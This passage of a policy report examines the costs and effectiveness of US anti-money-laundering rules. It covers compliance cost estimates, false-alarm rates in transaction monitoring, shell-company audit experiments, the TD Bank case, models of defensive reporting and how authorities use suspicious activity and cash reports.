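The lower end of that range, $3.7 billion, is doubtful. The upper end, $5.4 billion, is the average multiplied by about 9,000 institutions. The lower end appears to be the median, $414,300, multiplied by the same number, which doesn't give a total. If nine banks spend $1 each and the tenth spends $991, they spend $1,000 together, but ten times the median is $10. FinCEN's figures therefore support the upper end better than the lower.

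Even that is probably too low. FinCEN extrapolated from GAO's study of 11 institutions and a 2018 survey of community banks by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Together they provide much more information about small banks than about the largest ones. FinCEN admits that public data are scarce and that it can't estimate the total with any meaningful certainty.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost per year |
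|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions, for 2020 | US, all financial crime compliance | $35.2 billion |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions, published 2024 | US and Canada, all financial crime compliance | $61 billion |
| FinCEN, 2024 | US, AML programmes and SARs | $5.1–7.5 billion |
| FinCEN, 2026 | US banks and credit unions, AML programmes | $3.7–5.4 billion |

The sources roughly agree about large banks but disagree about small ones. LexisNexis puts average spending by large American firms at $20.5 million, and GAO estimated about $15 million and $21 million for the two largest banks it studied. LexisNexis's average for North American firms with assets below $10 billion is $2 million. The two community banks and two credit unions that GAO classed as large for their type had assets of between $100 million and $600 million, and they spent between $73,000 and $237,000. Some of LexisNexis's small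 firms are much larger than these four, but there are thousands of small institutions, so the total depends heavily on the average assumed for them. If 9,000 banks and credit unions spent $2 million each, the total would be $18 billion, over three times FinCEN's $5.4 billion. This is only a rough guide to where the gap comes from, because LexisNexis uses narrower size classes than this calculation does and includes insurers and investment firms.

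The U.S. compliance cost is probably higher than FinCEN's estimate. But it could reach $59 billion only if small firms spent many times what GAO found, or the biggest banks spent far more than any of these sources has recorded.

FinCEN has been planning to collect its own data on compliance costs, but only from non-bank firms. Money Laundering News' *Deregulation on the Horizon for Non-Bank Financial Institutions* (2025) describes a proposed survey of casinos, insurers, money services businesses and others. By April 2026, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026), FinCEN had decided to start with a voluntary pilot, which it would send only to money services businesses, through their trade associations. Firms that find the rules most burdensome may be the most willing to answer.

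Trade groups have also sent FinCEN their own figures. The American Fintech Council, for instance, surveyed its members and those of a partner group, and reported that nearly 40% of respondents spent more than $1 million a year on AML staff.

### What the law adds

The total cost of compliance is everything a firm spends on it. The incremental cost is the part the firm wouldn't spend without the law. Banks would check some customers and watch for fraud anyway, so only the incremental cost is a cost of the law.

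FinCEN's planned survey would ask firms how much of any overlapping cost is directly attributable to AML rules. GAO made a partial attempt to separate out AML costs. It excluded general banking software, and when an auditor also tested other things, GAO asked the bank what share of the contract was for AML. But it counted the full cost of identifying customers, even though banks would do some of that anyway.

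One of the community banks GAO studied shows how much this matters. It had assets of about half a billion dollars and spent about $168,000 on compliance in 2018. The first column of figures below is GAO's estimate. The percentages are invented, and represent two different guesses about how much of its spending on each item the bank would keep if Congress repealed the law.

| Item | Cost in 2018 | Kept if overlap is large | Kept if overlap is small |
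|---|---|---|---|
| Checking customers | $47,000 | 75% | 25% |
| Finding and reporting suspicious activity | $37,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Cash reports | $4,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Testing, training and written policies | $30,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Wire transfer records and other duties | $22,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Software and consultants | $28,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Cost | $168,000 in total | $78,000 due to the law | $156,000 due to the law |

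The bank spends the same amount in both cases, but the law costs twice as much under the second guess as under the first. If the same proportions applied to FinCEN's $5.4 billion, the incremental cost would be between $2.5 billion and $5 billion.

Better accounting can't completely solve this problem, because nobody can observe what the same bank would do without the law. Somebody has to estimate it, and that is usually the bank. A bank that wants lighter rules has good reason to say it would do very little on its own, while a supervisor defending the rules has good reason to say any sensible bank would do most of the work anyway.

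### What customers and the public pay

At some banks, customers as well as shareholders pay part of the cost of compliance. Of GAO's 11 institutions, only the credit union with many money services businesses charged a separate fee for it. Those businesses paid a monthly fee that covered some of the cost of monitoring and visiting them. Some of the other ten said they consider all their overheads, including compliance, when they set interest rates and account fees, so their customers pay part of the cost through slightly worse rates. GAO didn't estimate how much. If customers paid all of FinCEN's $5.1–7.5 billion, it would come to about $20 to $30 a year for each American adult.

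Taxpayers pay for supervision as well as for FinCEN. According to budgets FinCEN collected, the three main federal bank regulators spend about $4.75 billion a year on supervising banks. AML examinations account for only a fraction of this, and FinCEN doesn't say how large.

Compliance also takes up customers' time. GAO found that bank staff needed about half an hour to collect and review the information for a new personal account, and more than an hour for a business account. Its cost estimates include this staff time, but not the time customers spend finding documents or the time businesses wait for an account to open before they can take payments.

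The loss of privacy affects far more people than the delays do. Financial institutions filed more than 28.7 million reports in fiscal 2025, and Anthony points out that the vast majority concerned the use of cash, not a suspected crime. He argues that the government should need a warrant to get this information. A customer whose bank reports him loses some privacy even if no investigator opens the report, and he can't object to a SAR because the bank isn't allowed to tell him about it. The totals from LexisNexis, GAO and FinCEN count only what institutions spend, so they exclude this loss.

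People who can't get an account may lose the most. GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80% (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering risk. From the same survey, it estimated that 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew more attention from regulators (RegReport 2018).

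These are percentages of banks, not customers, so a bank that closed one account in the whole period counts as much as one that closed a thousand. Some closures will also have been what the law intends, since some of those customers were laundering money. Branches in the border region filed, on average, two and a half times as many SARs as branches in other high-risk counties.

Money transmitters, which many migrants use to send money home, are a clearer case of a whole type of business losing access to bank accounts. In another GAO survey, covering 2014 to 2016, 40 of the 86 responding banks with such customers had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering. Often the customer had failed to provide information the bank needed. But banks also said compliance costs had made these accounts unprofitable, which can happen even when the transmitter is honest.

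Banks can also cut off other banks. To make payments abroad, a bank often relies on a correspondent account, which is an account at a bank in the other country. If the correspondent decides that checking a small foreign bank costs more than the business is worth and closes its account, every customer of that bank may find it harder to pay suppliers or receive money from relatives abroad. None of the figures above measures this harm.

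Refusing customers also makes compliance look cheaper than it is. All but the largest of the 11 institutions in GAO's cost study said they kept costs down by avoiding certain products, customers or places. At least six didn't offer accounts to money services businesses, and five didn't offer online banking or didn't let people open accounts online. One small bank decided not to open a branch near a college campus because monitoring the many international students would be too risky and expensive. That decision lowered the bank's compliance costs, but the students had to bank somewhere else.

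## How often screening is wrong: false alarms and missed cases

Most of what the 11 banks GAO studied spent on suspicious activity went to monitoring transactions and investigating alerts. Large American banks file about one report for every 25 alerts. This fits the common claim that 90–95% of alerts are false, if "false" means only that the bank decided not to report the customer. It is much harder to estimate how many reports concern honest people, or how many launderers never set off an alert. Some of the best evidence on missed cases comes from researchers who emailed thousands of firms asking to set up anonymous companies and, later, to open bank accounts.

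### How reviewers clear alerts

A florist who deposits $9,000 in cash three days in a row in February may trigger the same filter as the dealer with the car wash. The reviewer checks last year's statements, sees the same peak around Valentine's Day and closes the alert. The car wash has no seasonal peak to explain its deposits, but its owner may say he has just signed up a taxi firm, and the reviewer has to decide whether to believe him.

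Banks also compare names with sanctions lists, which in the United States come mainly from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Because an exact search would miss people who leave out a middle name or whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, the software scores how similar two names are and raises an alert above a threshold. Suppose the list includes an Ivan Petrov born in 1961, and the bank has a customer named Iwan Petrow, a dentist born in 1988. A reviewer can clear him in a minute from his date of birth. If he is not a customer but only the recipient of a wire from another bank, the payment message may not include that date, and she may have to hold the money while she requests the date.

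A name match has a definite answer, because the dentist either is or isn't the man on the list, but banks seldom learn for certain whether a customer is laundering money. When a reviewer closes the alert on the car wash, she accepts an explanation that may be a lie.

### Why most alerts are false

Imagine a bank with 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1 in 1,000 launders money. Its software flags 80% of the launderers (the detection rate) and 2% of the honest customers (the false-alarm rate). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real base rate. The software flags 800 of the 1,000 launderers and 19,980 of the 999,000 honest customers. Only 800 of the 20,780 alerts are right, so precision is under 4%. The general formula is:

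precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

Here the software's false-alarm rate is 2%, but 96% of its alerts are false. The two measures are easy to confuse.

| Change to the example | Launderers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| Software flags every launderer | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
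| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1 customer in 100 launders | 8,000 | 19,800 | 28.8% |
| 1 customer in 10,000 launders | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

Detecting every launderer would barely raise the share of alerts that are right, because launderers are so rare. Reducing false alarms would raise it more, but for half the alerts to be right, the software could flag only about one honest customer in 1,250. The bank could get closer to that rate by raising its thresholds, though it would then miss more launderers.

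The software can be useful even when its precision is low. A flagged customer in the first row is 38 times as likely to be a launderer as a customer picked at random, but the bank has to review 26 alerts for every launderer flagged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a review costs and what catching a launderer is worth.

### Closed alerts and baseless reports

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports counts from a 2018 survey of 19 members of the Institute, a trade group for large American banks. These banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. That is one SAR for every 25 alerts, or 4%. If the other 96% were all false alarms, the rate would be slightly higher than is usually claimed.

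The true share of alerts that didn't contribute to a report may be lower, because a bank can combine several alerts about a customer in one report. If each report drew on two alerts, 92% of alerts would not have contributed to one. But some reports begin with an employee's suspicion instead of an alert, which would make the true share higher. The 90–95% range is therefore plausible for these banks, but the smallest of them had assets of around $50 billion. The survey doesn't cover the community banks and credit unions that make up most of the industry, or any firm that isn't a bank.

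The Institute wants Congress and the Treasury to reform the rules, and a large number of fruitless alerts helps its case. But banks have to track alerts and reports anyway, so these counts are probably more reliable than most survey answers. A survey by the consultancy EY (2018) supports this evidence. EY interviewed banks in several regions, including Switzerland and the Nordic countries, and found that the share of alerts turning into reports had not improved since 2014. The gap between retail and corporate banking was widening, so one figure for the whole industry doesn't show the differences between kinds of business.

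None of this shows how many alerts were really false. If reviewers at the invented bank report 90% of the launderers and, by mistake, 5% of the honest customers whose alerts they review, they file 720 reports on launderers and 999 on honest people. They close almost 92% of the alerts, which is within the usual range. But 80 of the closed alerts are about launderers, and 58% of the reports are about honest customers. The bank sees only 1,719 reports and 19,061 closed alerts, and doesn't know which were mistakes.

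At the banks that kept records of follow-up, investigators made inquiries about a median of 4% of SARs. This figure only hints at the quality of the reports, because investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A report that drew no inquiry wasn't necessarily baseless. GAO found in 2024 that the United States has no comprehensive, government-wide data on the outcomes of illicit finance investigations, so outsiders can't use outcomes to work out the share of baseless reports either.

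The Bank Policy Institute also asked banks about the roughly 2.36 million customers they had classed as high-risk. In 2017, banks filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of them, and law enforcement made inquiries about 0.3%. A bank that closes every high-risk account will therefore mostly be closing the accounts of people it saw no reason to report. The label may still be informative, since the SAR rate for ordinary customers could be far lower.

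In sanctions screening, the banks reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some found no true matches among their customers. The Institute's summary does not make clear whether this is a share of everything screened or only of the potential matches. The first seems more likely, and in that case the figure mainly reflects how rare sanctioned people are among the customers and payments of American banks. This may be partly because they know that American banks screen for them.

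Banks raise so many alerts partly because they fear penalties, which also leads them to report doubtful cases. Baer (2017), speaking for the banking industry, told Congress that compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to raise as many alerts and file as many reports as possible. He said that defensive reports also protect bank examiners, who measure written policies and filings, not whether a report helped the police. Banks have an interest in making this argument because they would like lighter rules, but it fits the incentives in the law.

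### Learning from past reports

Machine learning could cut the number of false alarms, but it is hard to tell whether it also catches more launderers. A proper test requires a list of customers who really were laundering money, and a bank has only a list of those it reported. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required FinCEN to set standards for testing such technology, according to GAO.

Suppose the hypothetical bank trains a model on last year's decisions, and the model reproduces them with 100% accuracy. It still flags 999 honest customers and misses 280 launderers, because the bank had recorded those customers as suspicious and those launderers as clean. The old software never flagged 200 of the launderers, and reviewers cleared the other 80.

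Such a model could still save a lot of work, because the bank would look at 1,719 customers instead of 20,780 and catch the same launderers. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 92% cut in alerts, and a bank manager might mistake that saving in staff time for an improvement in catching criminals.

Convictions would make better labels than reports, but they are few, come years later, and cover only people who were caught. A model could instead search for unusual behaviour without labels, but the bank's reviewers would have to judge what it found with the same limited knowledge they have now.

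### Asking for an anonymous company

Banks can't measure how many launderers they miss by checking a few customers at random. Among the 979,220 customers whom the invented bank's software never flagged, only about one in 4,900 is a launderer. The bank would have to investigate thousands of people to find one, and each investigation would have to be thorough enough to catch a launderer the software had missed.

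Researchers can get around this by posing as suspicious customers, because they then know what the firm should do. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tried this on corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. Many of those companies are shell companies, which exist on paper and do no business of their own. Most have lawful uses, but a shell company whose real owner nobody can trace is well suited to hiding criminal money.

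In 2011 and 2012, the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant said he wanted to set up a company to reduce his taxes, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential, and asked which identity documents he would have to supply. Proper identification meant a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for this, and 22% asked for no identification at all.

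The failure rate is 48% or 22%, depending on how strict the test is. A plain scan of a passport is easier to fake than a certified copy, but it still gives the police a lead. When the researchers later tested banks, they no longer required certification, and by that standard the failure rate here would be closer to 22%.

Both percentages leave out the providers who never answered. If they are included, 8.4% of the emails in the international sample led to an offer to set up a company without identity documents. A customer would have to email about 12 providers to get one such offer. This number is more useful for judging whether the rules stop anyone, because a criminal needs only one offer and can email 12 providers in an afternoon.

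The results are a fair test of deputization only in countries that regulated these providers, and many, including the United States, didn't. American firms, which had no legal duty to check their customers, did badly by the international standard. Over 40% of those that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for certified documents. Findley and colleagues report that providers in several countries that did regulate them almost always asked for identification, which is evidence that such duties can work when somebody enforces them.

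In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) analysed part of the same experiment, covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich OECD countries. The researchers had expected this, since tax havens depend on selling companies and have much to lose if FATF blacklists them. Mentioning the international rules also made tax-haven firms more careful, while firms elsewhere mostly ignored the mention. In a later survey, about 70% of the firms said they had not known of these rules.

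They also compared firms' behaviour with the grades that FATF gives countries. The grades for customer checks, whether by banks or by lawyers, company providers and similar businesses, predicted almost nothing. The grade for knowing who owns companies did predict behaviour, but it explained less than 4% of the variation. This suggests that the grades are a poor guide to whether the rules work in practice. Part of the reason may be that the grades varied little between countries. For checks by lawyers and the other non-bank businesses, 70% of countries got the lowest possible grade and none got the highest.

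### Did risky customers fare worse?

Firms are required to take more care with riskier customers. To test whether they do, the researchers randomly varied the sender's profile. The low-risk senders were consultants from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Those meant to signal a corruption risk came from countries such as Uzbekistan and Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. Those meant to signal a terrorism risk were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The table gives the outcomes in the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

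| Profile | Emails | No reply | Refused | No ID asked | Some ID asked | Certified ID asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 11% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 8% | 9% | 14% | 15% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 10% | 5% | 11% | 15% |

Providers ignored the risky customers more often, but did not openly refuse them more often. Findley and colleagues later sent a harmless enquiry to firms that had never replied, and most ignored that too, so silence usually isn't a judgment about the customer. But the original emails were assigned at random, so the additional 9 and 13 percentage points of silence must largely be due to the risky profiles, and some providers evidently saw the risk and didn't answer.

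The summary of *Global Shell Games* overstates the result for the corruption profile when it says that providers who replied were less likely to demand certified documents from these customers than from low-risk ones. In the international sample, 33% of replies to corruption risks asked for certified documents (65 of 199), compared with 34% of replies to low-risk customers (211 of 616). Nearly all of the drop from 19% to 15% in the table comes from a lower reply rate to the corruption profile. Providers who replied treated the two groups about the same, which is still a failure because the rules require extra care with corruption risks.

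The checks made some difference for a terrorist financier. According to the table, he would have to email about 18 providers to get an offer with no questions asked, while a corrupt official would have to email about 11, the same as an honest Norwegian.

The offers were made by email over a decade ago, and some providers might have asked for documents before completing a sale. The researchers also found most of the firms by searching the web, and less visible firms may be less careful. The federal register of company owners won't solve the problem in the United States, because GAO says the exemption for American companies covers over 99% of entities.

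### Asking banks for an account

A shell company without a bank account is of limited use to a launderer. The same researchers next legally set up companies in places with different reputations, including Australia, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. They wrote to about 5,000 banks three times each to ask for accounts. This time they used their real names and made no false statements, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime. They received 3,532 replies to 15,563 approaches, or 22.7%, according to their conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021).

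Banks refused more often when the company came from Pakistan, or when the email said the owner would not reveal his identity. Most other differences were small. Among banks that replied, companies from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh, which have serious reputations for corruption, fared much like companies from Australia or New Zealand. The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude in their summary of *Banking bad?* that banks "only marginally differentiated" between customers, if they did so at all.

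About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents didn't say that they had to be the real owner's. The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies, so a bank that accepted an assistant's passport would have had a genuine document from the wrong person. The car wash dealer who sends his cousin to the bank relies on the same weakness.

Banks also treated a company with $30 million in turnover much the same as one with $500,000. Findley and colleagues take this as a sign that banks follow standard procedures and don't weigh risk against profit for each customer. If greed were behind the lax checks, banks should have been more welcoming to the richer company. This interpretation is plausible, but the person who answers a bank's general enquiries may have no stake in the profit or the risk, and may send everyone the same form.

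That possibility also limits what we can learn from the experiment about banks' checks as a whole. The researchers measured how banks answered an email, and a bank might be careless in its first reply but thorough before it opens the account. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) nonetheless presented the results as showing that banks "turn a blind eye and accept" customers who may be risky.

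Some evidence counts against this charitable reading. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 review by the British regulator, which found that more than half the banks had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some bankers explained that the customer came from a respectable family or was very nice.

### Transactions that nobody monitored

Unlike Baer's compliance officers, who had good reasons to raise too many alerts, executives at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a reason to raise too few. They enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which required that the budget not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act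 and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank's software didn't monitor 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* states that the bank deliberately excluded most cheques and all domestic automated clearing house payments, the electronic transfers Americans use for wages and bills. The bank added no new monitoring rules between 2014 and late 2022, although regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns.

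A bank that screens very few payments may have few false alarms, because the payments it excludes from screening can't cause any. This is a good reason not to judge a bank by its false alarms alone.

Nearly all of the $18.3 trillion must have been ordinary payments, so it isn't an estimate of missed laundering either. Prosecutors identified three laundering networks that moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, equal to less than 0.004% of the unmonitored total. They may have missed other networks.

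Better software might not have stopped the largest of the three schemes, which moved more than $470 million through large cash deposits into accounts in other people's names. The launderers had given bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, and employees left the name of the person making the deposits off currency transaction reports that should have included it.

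## What authorities do with the reports

Government agencies searched firms' reports almost 64 million times in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), one of the few agencies that keep count, opened only 11.7% of their cases that year because of a report. The reports mostly help with cases that investigators already have, and people disagree about whether that justifies collecting so many. They also disagree about how much banks' defensive filing makes it harder to spot the reports that matter.

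### How fines can make reports useless

The economist Előd Takáts built a formal model of this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), named after the boy in the fable who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did. The model has one bank, one government and one money transfer:

1. The transfer is either laundering or honest, and the bank doesn't know which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not.
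3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer. Filing costs money, and the report can't convey how strong the suspicion was.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. More effort costs more but gives it a better chance of learning the truth.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an honest customer.

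A bank that gets a low signal will therefore report anyway if

chance of laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of filing

Suppose the bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of them laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The signal is high for 90 laundering transfers and 90 honest ones, and low for 10 laundering transfers and 810 honest ones. Only 1.2% of the low-signal transfers are laundering. If the government uncovers 2% of unreported laundering and a report costs $100 to file, the bank will report even these transfers once the fine exceeds $410,000.

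| Fine for a missed report | Reports filed | Laundering among them | Laundering uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| $100,000 | 180 | 90 | 72 |
| $1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |

With the middle fine, half the reported transfers are laundering, and the table assumes that the government investigates hard enough to uncover 80% of those cases. With the highest fine, the bank reports everything, so a report no longer shows which transfers are suspicious. Takáts (2011), the published version, describes this as more reports meaning less information. Only 10% of the reported transfers are now laundering, and in the model the government responds by putting a fifth as much effort into each report. It uncovers 16 cases, as many as when the bank reports nothing, but the bank now pays for monitoring and for 1,000 reports.

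His main remedy is to lower the fines, but not to zero, because with no fine the bank would stop monitoring. He also suggests charging banks for each report. In the example, a $200 fee would raise the cost of filing a report to $300, and the bank would not report everything unless the fine reached $1.23 million. A bank facing a $1 million fine would go back to filing 180 reports. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so the industry would be no poorer but each bank would still have a reason to file selectively. He also proposes a safe harbour, in which supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period.

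The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government would then investigate harder and discover more unreported laundering. Banks would be more likely to be fined for not reporting, so the old fine could push them into reporting everything. Takáts therefore thinks Congress may have been wrong to raise fines after September 2001.

Real reports are more informative than those in the model. A SAR includes a written account of what the bank noticed, and investigators can search the database by name. An investigator who already suspects the owner of the car wash will find the report on him however many others the database holds. Having too many reports is a much bigger problem for someone who reads them to find new suspects.

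### Fines, filings and prosecutions in the United States

Takáts thought American data fitted his theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal prosecutions in which laundering was the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that financial institutions increasingly saw filing more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious, as the way to stay out of trouble.

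This evidence is weak because it covers only a few years and has no comparison group. Prosecutions began to fall before 2002, when FinCEN started to impose these fines, although other fines had been rising since the 1990s. After September 2001, agencies may also have moved investigators from drug money to terrorism, which would reduce laundering prosecutions regardless of how good the reports were.

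SAR filings have kept growing, from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 (more than Judge and Kashyap's figure for that year) to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). But filings don't seem to jump whenever a bank gets a large fine. Fiscal 2025 began with the TD Bank case, and FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties that year, yet SARs rose by only about 2%. Banks may need more than a year to change their software and procedures. The ten biggest filers accounted for about 45% of SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, so a few banks also have a large effect on the total.

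### What inspections changed in Italy

The best test of the theory comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), researchers at the Bank of Italy and the Italian FIU studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them and took action against 192, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

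The researchers compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at similar banks that weren't inspected. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports than they otherwise would have. Nearly all of the increase came from banks that faced some action after the inspection, since banks that passed had little reason to change.

The inspected banks filed more reports of about the same quality. The FIU rates each report's risk from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgment. Reports rated 3 or higher rose by about 17% of their average number, and the rest by about 16%. The share of high-risk reports didn't change significantly. If the banks had been reporting indiscriminately, most of the additional reports should have been poor ones.

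The banks' own ratings improved more. Reports they rated high-risk rose by 17%, while those they rated low-risk rose by only 7%. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at spotting risk, or may have wanted to look as if they had. The FIU didn't see the same improvement, which favours the second explanation. Inspections aside, banks rated about 65% of their reports high-risk, while the FIU rated only half of them high-risk.

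The study is limited because inspectors don't choose banks at random, and the researchers could match banks only on things they could measure, such as size, region and past reporting. The researchers also worked for the two authorities that carry out the inspections. Finally, a high rating from an FIU isn't proof of a crime. The later journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), partly deals with this last problem by adding data on what investigators did with the reports, and again finds that the increase included reports that were useful to them.

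These results are consistent with Takáts's model, in which a stronger threat improves reporting up to a point. Italian banks may not have reached that point, and American banks, which face much larger penalties, may have passed it. A comparison of the United States and the Netherlands by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden, summarised by Gara and colleagues, suggests this. When both countries replaced fixed reporting rules with banks' own assessments of risk, Dutch reports became more informative, while American reports only became more numerous. Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to the Dutch preference for educating banks over punishing them. But with only two countries, many other differences between them could explain the result.

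Even where the reports are reasonably good, authorities pursue few of them. Europol found in 2017 that about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports in the EU led to further investigation. That figure is an imperfect measure of how useful the reports are, because an FIU with a small staff will investigate a smaller share of equally good reports, and a report that nobody pursues today may turn up in a search three years later.

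### Cash reports that nobody opens

American firms and individuals filed 28.7 million reports in fiscal 2025. Only 4.8 million were suspicious activity reports (SARs), while 21.5 million were currency transaction reports (CTRs). Most of the rest were declarations of foreign bank accounts, which the account holders file themselves.

Investigators never open most CTRs. *Currency Transaction Reports* (GAO, 2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of 167 million CTRs filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023. The share was only 7.6% even for reports from 2014, which had been available the longest.

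Several large federal agencies also copy the data into their own systems, and the portal figures don't include use of those copies. When GAO combined the two sources for fiscal 2023, it found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the 167 million reports during that year. This figure covers most systems but only one year, so it can be lower than the 5.4%, which covers ten years of portal use. The share of reports that any agency has ever accessed must be at least 5.4%, but nobody has calculated it.

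Access records can also overstate or understate how much investigators use the reports. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. The IRS's system records an access when a CTR appears on a page with other information, even if the user ignores it. But an investigator can also read a report's main details on the portal's results page without opening it, and this leaves no record.

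Agencies accessed 52% of CTRs that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3% of those that named five or fewer. This is probably because reports with more names match more searches, not because investigators preferred them for their quality. Investigators had told GAO that the very long reports are hard to interpret.

A CTR can also be useful even if nobody reads it. Investigators told GAO that criminals split their deposits to avoid CTRs, and that this structuring can lead to a SAR. Firms recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in their SARs each year from 2019 to 2023. But some customers split deposits because they dislike giving a bank their personal details, and the bank has to report them too.

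GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% responded. It estimated that 96% of agencies used CTRs, 91% considered them important, and 67% used them at least occasionally to identify the need for a new investigation. Many agencies had also told GAO in 2020 that CTRs were an important source. However, agencies don't pay for the reports, so they have little reason to want fewer.

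About 90% of agencies could have used SARs instead of CTRs, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused CTRs, for instance by raising the reporting threshold, and FinCEN agreed. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation since 1972, it would have been about $73,000 in 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs each year since 2014.

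An IRS figure seems to count against this. In 46% of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had at least one CTR for less than $20,000 (*Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 2026). Those reports wouldn't exist if the threshold were $20,000. But many of these suspects probably had larger CTRs or a SAR as well, and the IRS doesn't say in how many cases the small report made a difference.

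### How many cases begin with a report

In February, the IRS (2026) announced that its investigators use the reports in nearly all their cases. It counted the 94% of cases in which somebody searched the reports, whether or not the search found anything.

By a stricter measure, the main suspect had at least one filing in 88.6% of new investigations. In the three years to fiscal 2025, this share was 99% for refund fraud and similar offences but 63% for employment tax evasion, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. As with the older figure that Judge and Kashyap cite, a match doesn't show that the filing helped. The IRS also reports a 98% conviction rate for cases with a filing, but gives no rate for cases without one. Since nearly nine in ten cases have a filing, the 98% must be close to the rate for all its cases.

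In the best available evidence, 11.7% of investigations began with a report. This suggests that the reports are sometimes the first sign of a problem, though Guy Ficco, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, said they are "often the first signal that something isn't right". Of the investigations that began with a report, 89.3% began with a SAR, 9.2% with a CTR and 1.5% with a report of a large cash payment to a business.

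Anthony, in his critique for the Cato Institute, missed this. He wrote that SARs started 11.7% of investigations and CTRs 9.2%. He then estimated from earlier years that the IRS had opened 2,631 investigations, and concluded that around 275 had begun with a report. That is what you get by multiplying 2,631 by 10.45%, the average of the two percentages. It would be wrong to average them and just as wrong to add them, which would give 550. The right calculation is simpler:

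2,631 × 11.7% = 308

By coincidence, 275 is also the number of cases that began with a SAR (89.3% of 308), so Anthony may have reached it that way. If so, his arithmetic was right, but he left out the cases that began with other reports.

The IRS's own figures allow a better estimate of the total number of investigations. Its section on CTRs refers to 1,710 investigations, almost certainly the 66.8% in which the main suspect had a CTR. That implies a total of about 2,560, of which about 300 would have begun with a report: roughly 270 with a SAR, 28 with a CTR and a handful with a report from a business. This is consistent with what the IRS told GAO, which was that about 35 cases a year began with CTRs in fiscal 2020–2022. If CTRs had started 9.2% of all investigations, there would have been about 235 such cases.

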